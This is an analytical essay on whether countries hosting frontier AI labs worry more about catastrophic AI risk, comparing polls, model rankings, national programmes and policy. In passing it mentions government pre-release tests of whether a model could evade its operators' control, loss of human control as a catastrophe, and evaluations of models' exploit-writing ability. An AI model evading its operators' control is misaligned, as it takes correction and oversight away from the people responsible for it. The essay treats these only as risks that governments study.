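# Do countries that host frontier AI labs worry more about catastrophic AI risk?

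## What is being compared: frontier labs, capable countries and kinds of concern

Frontier AI labs are organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nearly all do their main research in the United States, China or Britain. Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore have strong AI research and industry but no frontier lab. Concern about an AI catastrophe also differs between countries, and one explanation, the proximity hypothesis, is that concern is higher in countries that host frontier labs.

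Public opinion in the two largest AI powers fits the hypothesis badly. In Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of 19 countries, the United States had the second-highest level of fear and China the second-lowest, although both build frontier models. Japan and South Korea had low levels of fear compared with other rich countries, as the hypothesis predicts.

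The testable hypothesis is that the public, AI researchers and government of a country with a frontier lab each show more concern about catastrophic AI risk than the same group in a capable country without one. No published study appears to test this directly, so the evidence has to come from opinion polls, surveys of researchers and official documents, most of them produced for other purposes.

### Frontier, catastrophe and concern

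A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models, and a host country is one where a frontier lab does its main research. The highest capability rises with each leading release, so a lab that doesn't keep up stops being a frontier lab. Journalists and governments often use "frontier" more loosely. *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026), for example, calls the start-up Sarvam "India's frontier model company", which describes its standing in India, not in the world.

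Catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Job losses, biased decisions and misinformation can do great damage, but not on that scale, and worry about them does not reliably indicate worry about catastrophe. A person may expect to lose a job to AI and still find talk of extinction absurd. Morning Consult asked whether AI was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to the respondent's country, and the firm suspects that fear for white-collar jobs explains some of the high levels of concern in rich countries. Its ranking is therefore evidence about the hypothesis only to the extent that general unease about AI and fear of catastrophe are correlated.

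Concern here means the belief that a catastrophe is likely enough or grave enough to act on. People show it in survey answers, in the research they choose and in the policies they adopt. Framing is the choice of words used to present a risk, and it can hide concern or exaggerate it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are both AI safety institutes in the general sense, meaning government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, but neither has "safety" in its name. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers, among other things, their tests of how well a new Chinese model could write exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. A reader who judged the two governments' concern by the institutes' names would miss that work.

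### Three ways to measure proximity

The simplest measure is whether any frontier lab does its main research in the country. This is easy to apply, but it gives the United States and China the same value, and Japan the same value as a country with no AI industry. It also ignores the number of labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong labs in China.

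A finer measure counts leading models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, uses the research group Epoch AI's list of "notable" models. It counts 50 American models for 2025, 30 Chinese, five South Korean, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The chart covers only selected places, so Japan and India may have produced some even though they don't appear. "Notable" is also a lower bar than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being historically significant or highly cited. South Korea's LG AI Research and the Chinese lab DeepSeek each had four notable models in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American one that February, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

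Measuring by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids giving small and large models equal weight. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a ratio of roughly 33 to 1. The ratio falls to about 4 to 1 if OpenAI's GPT-5 replaces Grok 4. Epoch AI labels all three estimates speculative, and the big American labs no longer publish the figures needed to check them.

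The third measure is how many months ago the world's best model first reached the level that a country's best model has now. Epoch AI makes this calculation possible by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score at the end of March, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was eight months behind. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

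The same gap can look trivial when measured in score rather than time. Stanford HAI put the lead of Anthropic's best model over its Chinese rivals at 2.7% in March 2026. A month later CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The two results come from different tests, but they conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has climbed about 14 points a year since September 2024, from a starting level near 137, and at that pace a gap of a few per cent equals several months of progress.

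Estimates of how far China trails the frontier changed during 2026. In July Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Silicon Valley as jolted. But the British and American institutes found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest models at cyber tasks, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind overall, with six as his best guess. By late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said the lag could be up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Four to nine months is a fair range, and short enough to count China among the hosts of frontier labs.

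| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Distance from the best model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | None | Host |
| China | 30 | About 4 to 9 months in 2026 | Host |
| Britain | 1 | None in late 2025, if Gemini counts as British | Host, doubtful |
| France | 1 | About 8 months in May 2025 | Capable non-host, doubtful |
| South Korea | 5 | 47 points against 63 on a common index, August 2026 | Capable non-host |
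| Canada | 1 | No estimate | Capable non-host |
| Japan | Not in the chart | No estimate | Capable non-host |
| India | Not in the chart | No estimate | Capable non-host |

Singapore is also a capable non-host. By Stanford HAI's count, Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head.

### Britain and France

Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and the people who compile the data disagree about which country to assign it to. Epoch AI's summary attributes every frontier model since 2023 to the United States, but its data table lists Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. The AI Index counts DeepMind's research under Google in its figures by organisation, and its country chart shows one British model for a year in which Google released 12.

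Britain counts as a host country if hosting means being where a lab does its main research. DeepMind's London staff talk to British officials, teach at British universities and hire British graduates, regardless of who owns the company. If concern instead depends on ownership, Britain belongs with the non-host countries, and with so few countries in the comparison, moving one can change the result.

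France is harder to classify than its single notable model suggests. Mistral, a Paris company, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 134.9. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level the previous September, so the French lag is about eight months, well within the range for Chinese models. But DeepSeek's R1 had already passed the same level in January, and Epoch AI's margin of error for the Mistral model runs from about 125 to 136. The low end would put it level with the first GPT-4, from March 2023. France fits better with the non-hosts, but a result that depends on this classification deserves little trust.

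### National model programmes in South Korea, Japan and India

All three governments are paying for models of their own, and South Korea has set the most explicit target. In June 2025 it launched a competition between national teams to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). In the second evaluation, in August 2026, the best Korean entry scored 47 on an index that combines several benchmarks, while the top American models scored 61 to 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Meeting the target would have required a score above 57. Motif Technologies built the best-scoring Korean entry, but the judges eliminated it, largely because users rated it lower. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

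The government responded with a second, much larger programme. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. Companies must match the public money. According to Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, the programme should begin in March 2027, a month after the older competition picks its two finalists. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung, the official in charge, told reporters that matching the richest American companies was unrealistic and that the goal was to come close to China's best open models (Ahn, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). By its own government's reckoning, then, South Korea does not yet host a frontier lab. If the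 project succeeds, it will become a host, and the hypothesis predicts that Korean concern should then rise relative to Japan's. Measuring that change would test the hypothesis better than any comparison available today.

*Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Noetra, a Japanese company with 44 investors including SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, plans to use 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs. That is nearly three times the Korean order. Japan's industry ministry announced 387.3 billion yen in aid in June 2026, according to *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), and *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (yam News, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1 trillion yen. Unlike the Korean project, the money is for a model that can control robots and factory equipment. Noetra expects to show a first version in the fiscal year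 ending in March 2027 and to have the full computing site ready in 2028. Even a very good model of this kind might not make Japan a frontier lab host, since a frontier model has to be general-purpose.

India has spread its support across many projects. In July 2026 the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told Parliament that the state's IndiaAI Mission had picked 20 model proposals, including Sarvam's models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and had granted 237 projects about 9.3 million hours of GPU time, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The 10,000 GPUs that South Korea intends to buy could supply that many hours in 39 days, and they are newer than most chips now in use. The mission's latest product is Chariot-1, a family of models launched on 26 November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under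 IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* describes a larger system that Sarvam plans to build from scratch in India. Sarvam raised $345 million in 2026, about a tenth of what the Korean state alone has set aside.

### Three groups and the problem of confounders

No country has a single level of concern. Among Americans, 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, against 23% of the public, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). That question is about jobs, not catastrophe, but the 50-point gap shows that a national average can hide large differences. Researchers, officials and the public also have different kinds of contact with the labs. A researcher may have worked at one, or trained with people who did. Ministers can summon a lab's managers for a briefing. Most of the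 public know AI through products and news, which also easily reach people in countries without frontier labs. The hypothesis could therefore hold for researchers or officials but not for the public, so each group needs its own test.

A confounder is a third factor that is correlated with both hosting labs and concern, and can make one look like the cause of the other. Wealth is the obvious candidate, because rich countries can afford frontier labs and also have many office workers who fear for their jobs. If Americans worry more than Indians, wealth could explain the whole difference. Comparing the United States with Japan, which is also rich, removes much of that problem, though the two countries still differ in language, politics and much else.

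It is harder to decide whether to adjust for trust in technology companies. Morning Consult found more fear of AI in countries where people trust the industry less. If that distrust has causes unrelated to hosting labs, it is a confounder, and a fair test should compare countries with similar levels of trust. But hosting labs may itself reduce trust, through disputes over privacy, monopoly and the political activities of the labs' owners. Distrust would then be one way that hosting raises concern, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect.

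## The case that hosting frontier labs raises concern

An AI catastrophe would cross borders, and people in Tokyo can use most of the same models as people in San Francisco, so the proximity hypothesis needs a reason why a lab's location would affect concern. Hosting labs could plausibly raise concern because a host country may hear about dangers sooner, test models before release, have more power over the labs, and have more people nearby who work on AI safety. Several writers argue for one or two of these four mechanisms, but none states the whole hypothesis.

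### Information

Staff at frontier labs work with new models before outsiders can. Some are alarmed by what they see and talk about it with friends, reporters and politicians, many of whom live nearby. If this mechanism matters, concern should be highest among the researchers and officials who know lab staff personally. Public concern should differ less between countries, because most people learn about AI from the news.

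News about frontier labs crosses borders quickly. The American magazine Fortune covered Jacob Coxon's resignation on 9 September in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). People in Singapore and India could read about it the same day in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) and The Pioneer's *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk over the next few days, but the hypothesis holds only if the surge was bigger in the United States than in Singapore.

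Private information spreads less easily than public information. According to The Pioneer, Coxon wrote that executives soften their wording for the press and express fear in private. These private conversations mostly happen where the labs are, and they are the strongest reason to expect officials in Washington to be better informed than officials in Tokyo.

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that most "middle powers", roughly the G20 countries other than the United States and China, underestimate the speed of AI progress. His main evidence is their response to the Biden administration's diffusion framework, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited AI chip exports accordingly. The rule put India in the second tier, which threatened any plan for large Indian data centres, yet Leicht saw no serious reaction from the top of the Indian government or most other governments.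 Only the United Arab Emirates negotiated hard. He considers Britain uniquely aware among the middle powers, which fits the hypothesis if DeepMind is the reason, but Britain's close ties to Washington could also explain it.

Policymakers can be aware of AI progress without worrying about catastrophe. The Emirates understood the importance of AI and responded by trying to buy more chips. Leicht also reports that visits by the heads of AI labs made many European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch. So information from a lab can reduce concern when listeners distrust the source, and American or Chinese listeners may not be more trusting.

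### Access

A government that tests a model before release may learn that the model can help design a pathogen or evade its operators' control. Its officials can then take that specific finding to a minister, while officials elsewhere have to wait for the release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the US government up to 30 days with a model before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a Geneva security institute.

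If this mechanism is right, levels of concern should differ greatly between governments, especially between their technical staff. Researchers who work for or advise the testing bodies should also become more concerned. The public would learn little, since GCSP expects some of the evaluations to be secret. The direction of the effect depends on the results, because a test that finds nothing alarming should reassure the testers.

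Concern may also lead to access, since a worried government has more reason to ask for it. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes how Mythos, a new frontier model, put AI safety back on the agenda between the United States and China in May, a month before Trump's order. Showing that access raises concern would require officials' views from before and after the tests.

Hosting also matters less for open models, which anyone can download and test after release. The American institute CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 without any authority over the Chinese company that built it. The advantage of hosting is therefore greatest for closed models in the weeks before release.

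### Leverage

A state that can restrain a lab has more reason to pay for research on the danger, because it can act on what it learns. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* acknowledges that policy made where AI is developed has "outsized leverage over the entire world". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) likewise expects the most important safety decisions to come from within the two countries, out of national self-interest.

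China's treatment of DeepSeek shows how much power a host can have. After the success of the company's R1 model, provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its leaders, and some staff reportedly surrendered their passports (Singer and Sheehan, 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). The aim was to protect secrets, not to reduce catastrophic risk. But a government could use the same powers to stop a dangerous project, and foreign governments have no equivalent powers.

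Countries without labs can still regulate which models companies sell to their citizens. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts this gives them much influence. The European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to enlist the US government against it. He also argues that such attempts use a country's limited influence on a global goal at the expense of its own interests. This argument applies to Asian states too. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests middle powers could demand a pause in AI development if the United States were heading for total dominance, but concedes the United States might refuse. In an interview with Reed, Leicht proposes instead that allied democracies build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

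Leverage mostly affects what people do about a risk. A Japanese official may consider a catastrophe just as likely as an American official does, but see no useful policy to adopt. The mechanism therefore predicts large differences between host countries and others in laws and research budgets, somewhat smaller ones in what researchers study (since governments fund much of their work), and almost none in how the public answers surveys.

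Having no power over AI development can also be frightening. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, published in Asterisk, argues that the 193 countries without a frontier developer face the biggest risks to their economic welfare and physical security, and that lab employees, with their valuable shares, should worry least. It mostly considers a world in which AI works well for its makers, so it covers extinction less, and shares offer no protection from that. Leicht expects the harms from misuse to appear early in middle powers, whose governments are less prepared, and wants them to invest in defences. A country can prepare for an engineered pandemic without controlling the lab whose model helped to cause it. The leverage argument is therefore stronger for loss of control, which only the developers and their governments can prevent directly, than for terrorism. Even for loss of control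 there are exceptions, such as South Korea, which has no frontier lab but has passed a law covering the most powerful models.

### Community

Labs attract safety researchers, and funders and campaigners follow them. Students then meet people who take catastrophic risk seriously, and some go on to advise governments. If hosting labs raises concern in this way, the effect would be largest among researchers and would appear within countries too. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, for example, would be more concerned than those elsewhere in the United States. Governments would become more concerned next, where scientists have influence, and the public last, if at all.

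The spread of concern from scientists to government is well documented in China. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces it to a small scientific elite. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI lab, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans, and concluded that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Gao had led a study session for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020. In 2023 he and several Western scientists called on technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

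In July 2024 China's party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, listing AI with threats such as unsafe food and biological hazards. In early 2025 China gained a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits its creation to an internationally connected group of Chinese policy experts.

These events support the community mechanism but don't necessarily show that frontier labs played a role. Gao and Yao raised their concerns years before DeepSeek-R1, and Yao had spent 30 years at American universities. Sheehan finds that discussion of AI safety in China grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT, an American product. Much of the Chinese safety research came from universities, and the leading companies published relatively little. The concern may have come from contact with foreign scientists,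 which Japan and South Korea could have without a frontier lab.

The evidence from company policies is also mixed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published plans for handling severe risks from their models. Most are American and none is Chinese, but the list includes South Korea's Naver and Canada's Cohere. Sixteen Chinese companies did announce safety commitments around the time of R1's release, and Singer and Sheehan find these substantially similar to those that companies from around the world made in Seoul in May 2024.

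### Jobs, lobbying and the race

Hosting also gives a country reasons to downplay the risk. Labs bring jobs and tax revenue, and their owners can lobby against rules that would slow them down. In April 2023, China's internet regulator proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Baidu, which had released a chatbot to invited users a month earlier, quietly lobbied for changes, and Chinese scholars published criticisms. By July the regulator had softened the rules considerably. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to the criticism, China's weak economy, and its wish to catch up with the United States. The rules mainly concerned information, but a company that can weaken them can probably also weaken rules on catastrophic risk.

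Rivalry between the United States and China, the two largest hosts, may matter more than money. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in the United States, that the country must slow down before it loses control of AI but can't unless China does, and China won't. Someone who accepts this argument can fear a catastrophe and still oppose measures to prevent it. Chinese policy advisers have a saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

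Companies have encouraged this thinking. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing published its national AI plan and the defence contractor Booz Allen co-wrote a sponsored magazine article comparing the contest to the space race. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US government has since opposed individual states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it fears they would hold back development.

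The reaction to the warnings of September 2026 showed the same priorities. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces", also according to Reuters (cited in Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in one essay for both a slowdown and a ban on selling powerful AI chips to China. The Chinese government treated the essay as an attack (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese technology and policy experts were sceptical of a slowdown but didn't reject it outright, and their reactions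 resembled those in the United States (Zhuang, 2026, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*).

Rivalry between the United States and China doesn't always reduce concern about AI risk, because each government has reason to fear an unsafe system built by the other. After the Beijing summit in May, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. By September, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Countries without frontier labs also have commercial reasons to play down the risk, especially South Korea, which is spending heavily to catch up.

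### The net effect and how to test it

The hypothesis is that hosting frontier labs makes a country more concerned about catastrophic AI risk, on net, than it would be if the labs were somewhere else. The four mechanisms increase concern, while commercial interests and rivalry mostly reduce it. Nobody can observe how concerned the same country would be without its labs, so similar countries without labs have to serve as the comparison.

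Unless the hypothesis predicts that hosting labs raises concern on balance, it would fit any level of concern. A supporter could attribute high American concern to the nearby labs and low American concern to the race with China.

Singer and Sheehan come closest to an argument about the net effect, though they look only at China over time. They find that the government loosens its control of technology when it thinks China is behind and tightens it when it thinks China is strong, and that concern about frontier AI safety appeared to be rising after R1. If South Korea followed the same pattern, its government might play down the risk while catching up and take it more seriously afterwards. But China's record fits this pattern only partly. The Communist Party called for safety oversight in 2024, when China still thought itself behind, and much of the later tightening concerned secrets and political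 content.

Several findings would count against the hypothesis:

- People in Japan and South Korea worry as much about extinction from AI as people in the United States, Britain and China do, when pollsters ask them all the same question.
- AI researchers in countries without frontier labs think a catastrophe as likely as researchers in host countries do. It would also count against the hypothesis if researchers with close ties to labs were no more worried than their compatriots without them.
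- Governments without frontier labs do as much about catastrophic risk as host governments, relative to the size of their AI programmes.
- A country's concern doesn't rise after its labs reach the frontier, or rises just as much in similar countries over the same period.

Large differences in concern among host countries would suggest that other causes matter more than hosting, though they would not refute the hypothesis. China and the United States already differ widely on a related question. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in an Asterisk essay on Chinese optimism.

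For governments, budgets and testing programmes are better evidence of concern than speeches, because a minister who fears a catastrophe may still deny it to protect an industry or a lead over a rival. Comparing groups could also help identify the cause of any difference between countries. If host governments act more on the risk but their publics worry no more than other publics, access and leverage are the most likely causes. If only researchers differ, that would suggest community matters most.

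## Rival explanations: wealth, language, trust, funding, economic strategy, diplomacy and culture

The proximity hypothesis has at least seven rival explanations. Wealth, trust and culture would act mainly on the public, philanthropic funding on researchers, and economic strategy and diplomacy on governments. A shared language could affect all three groups. Some of these explanations would mean that hosting labs has no effect on concern, while others could be true alongside the proximity hypothesis or describe how hosting raises concern.

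### Wealth

AI does office work much better than farm work, so people in rich countries have more reason to think it could replace them. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) measured how exposed jobs are to AI automation in 141 countries. Each country's score is the estimated share of work AI could automate in each occupation, averaged across the country's workforce. Luxembourg scored highest, at 0.37, and Burundi lowest, at 0.14. Office and knowledge jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States but only 14% in India. The white-collar share of employment accounts for 91% of the variation in scores, and national income for 77%.

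Murugan and colleagues suggest that exposure may explain why people in richer countries are less optimistic about AI at work. Individual workers show a similar pattern. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI would replace them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says that people in emerging economies may instead see AI as infrastructure that makes workers more skilled, but it describes the reasons for national differences as speculative.

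The exposure scores support only the link between wealth and worry about jobs. To account for fear of catastrophe too, the wealth explanation needs another assumption. Watching a machine do their own job might make people readier to believe more dramatic claims about AI, or people with secure incomes might have more time to think about remote dangers. There is little evidence for either possibility.

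Singapore is the best place to separate wealth from proximity. Its exposure score is also 0.37, and 74% of its workers have white-collar jobs, but it has no frontier lab. If wealth drives concern, Singaporeans should worry at least as much as Americans. *My Boss the Computer* (2021), a study of attitudes towards AI managers, found more caution in Europe and North America than in poorer regions, but less anxiety in East Asia, despite its prosperity. The East Asian result casts some doubt on the wealth explanation but doesn't refute it, because the study wasn't about catastrophic risk and AI was far weaker in 2021.

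Wealth could explain the same differences between countries as proximity to AI labs. China would help to separate the two explanations because it hosts labs and is much poorer than Japan, but the exposure data don't include it.

### Language

Most well-known warnings about AI come out in English, as essays, interviews, books and resignation letters. A reader in Sydney or Toronto can read them directly, while one in Osaka depends on an editor choosing to have them translated. English speakers also share podcasts, films and social media accounts, so an argument that becomes popular in California can spread to Australia in a day.

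Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* and YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* both group Canada and Australia with the United States and Britain as generally negative about AI. Neither Canada nor Australia has a frontier lab. If proximity to labs explains concern about catastrophe, the level in these two countries should be closer to that of France or Germany, whereas if language explains it, the level should match that of the United States.

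However, news about AI harms differs even between countries that share a language. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the harms reported in about 12,000 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Malicious use of AI appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles and 38.0% of British ones, but only 31.1% of American ones. Inequality, job losses and environmental damage, counted as one category, appeared in 37.3% of American articles and 28.9% of Indian ones.

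*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same team, covers about 16,000 English-language articles from 27 countries. Existential risks, meaning extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.2% of the articles overall and 9.0% of those from European outlets, with the lowest share in Africa. So newspapers in the same language can differ noticeably in how often they mention catastrophe. But both studies leave out the Japanese, Korean and Chinese press, which would be the most useful comparison for testing the language explanation.

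If the language explanation is right, researchers and officials in India and Singapore, many of whom work in English, should be more concerned than those in Japan and South Korea, even though none of the four countries has a frontier lab. Within Japan, people who follow English-language news should worry more than people who don't, although those who choose to read about AI in English may have been more worried to begin with.

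The language and proximity explanations can both be right. If the news that alarms Australians comes from people who work at American labs, the labs are still causing concern, which spreads to wherever people read English. Part of the information mechanism would then hold, but a country wouldn't have to host a lab to feel the effect.

### Trust

Few people can examine a frontier model themselves, so they judge it by the companies that build it and the governments that are supposed to control those companies. Ipsos attributes American pessimism about AI to widespread distrust and says AI feeds the belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* gives a similar explanation for Japan, which has no frontier lab. The Japanese have little trust in government, business or the media, and the government and large companies are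 promoting AI. Distrust of these promoters can spread to AI itself, as it did to Japan's My Number identity card. Conversely, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that Southeast Asians are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself. But it notes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, is almost absent from the empirical research. The evidence on trust therefore comes from attitudes towards chatbots, medical tools and facial recognition, and applying it to catastrophic risk is a guess.

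Distrust could even make people less concerned, as Leicht found with the European policymakers who suspected a sales pitch. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) describe two routes to a favourable view of AI in general in *Conditional Values*. On the "stewardship" route, people welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it. On the "substitution" route, they welcome it because they distrust human officials and hope a machine will be less corrupt or biased. The survey data they use can't show which route people take, since nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace an institution.

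If distrust can lead to either fear or indifference, no evidence could refute it as an explanation. The usual version, in which distrust leads to fear, predicts that the Japanese worry more than the Chinese, who tend to report high trust in their institutions. The proximity explanation predicts the reverse. Finding little fear among the Japanese would count against both the usual version and the foundation's account, unless distrust in Japan leads to indifference. That is plausible, since many Japanese who don't use AI say they have no need of it.

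The distrust must also vary enough between countries to explain the differences in concern. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review centred on the United States and Britain, reports low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. If the Japanese and South Koreans are equally sceptical of those companies, trust can't explain much of the difference in concern.

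### Philanthropic funding

The organised movement to prevent AI catastrophe is older than the frontier labs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute started in the United States in 2000, under another name, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. DeepMind followed in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. In the late 2010s Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the field's largest funder. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants have paid for research posts, student courses and policy fellowships, mostly in the United States and Britain.

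Critics conclude that much of the concern exists because donors with unusual beliefs paid for it, and that it would shrink without their money. People inside the movement describe this funding more kindly, as building a research field. They point out that a young scientist can't spend five years studying loss of control of AI unless somebody pays for it. Some organisers of AI safety groups in Asia say their main problem is a shortage of money, though others say money will achieve little in a country that hasn't decided what to work on.

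Funding may also have helped to create the labs. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer way to develop advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, whose stated purpose was safety. To that extent, concern about AI risk preceded the labs. The movement would then be a confounder, because it helped to produce both the labs and the worried researchers around them.

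If donors instead follow the labs because the relevant researchers are there, funding is part of the community mechanism and supports the proximity hypothesis. The dates suggest that the movement started independently of the labs but grew alongside them, so both accounts are probably partly true.

China can help separate the effect of hosting labs from the effect of funding. It has many strong labs but little Western philanthropic money, partly because a law in force since 2017 requires foreign charities to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor. If funding drives concern, Chinese AI researchers should be less concerned than American and British ones. The early warnings from Wen Gao and Andrew Yao are some evidence against this, although Yao made his best-known appeal together with Western scientists.

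Singapore may soon provide a test in the other direction. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation from California, opened its first foreign office there in July 2026. If Singaporean researchers become more concerned over the next few years while the country still has no frontier lab, that would favour funding over proximity to a lab as the explanation. This test would be imperfect, because donors and organisations tend to choose places where people already agree with them. A fairer test would compare research groups that won grants with similar groups that narrowly missed out.

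### Economic strategy

The obvious danger for a government that is behind in AI is staying behind. Japan's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 says the country "cannot afford to fall behind" and ties AI to industrial competitiveness and national security. The governing party wants Japan to be the most "AI-friendly" country in the world. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the government hesitates to regulate because it fears stifling innovation, although about 70% of the public favours stricter rules.

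Such a government may still think catastrophe is possible. If the leading countries agreed to stop training models above today's highest capability, the American labs would keep their lead, while Japanese and South Korean companies would need the agreement to leave them room to catch up. Officials in a country that has just spent billions on chips have good reason to suspect that warnings of extinction will lead to rules written by the leading countries. They also know that if a minister repeats those warnings at home, opponents may quote them to argue against the next budget.

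France is an example from outside Asia. During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act in 2023, the French government pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models, out of concern for Mistral's prospects. The Act still places duties on the developers of the most powerful models, so a group of countries without an undisputed frontier lab was willing to accept limits. South Korea's law on powerful models is also difficult to reconcile with this explanation.

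If economic strategy decides how governments talk about risk, Singapore's government should show more concern than South Korea's, because South Korea is trying to reach the frontier while Singapore has put more of its effort into testing other people's AI. The proximity hypothesis gives no reason to expect a difference, since neither country has a frontier lab. China hosts frontier labs but is still several months behind, so the strategy explanation predicts that its government will resist limits until the country catches up. Singer and Sheehan found roughly this pattern, with exceptions.

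American officials oppose limits on AI because they fear losing their lead, so this explanation can't apply only to countries that are behind. It has to be that a government resists limits when it thinks the race is close, which would lower official concern in host countries as well as in those trying to become hosts.

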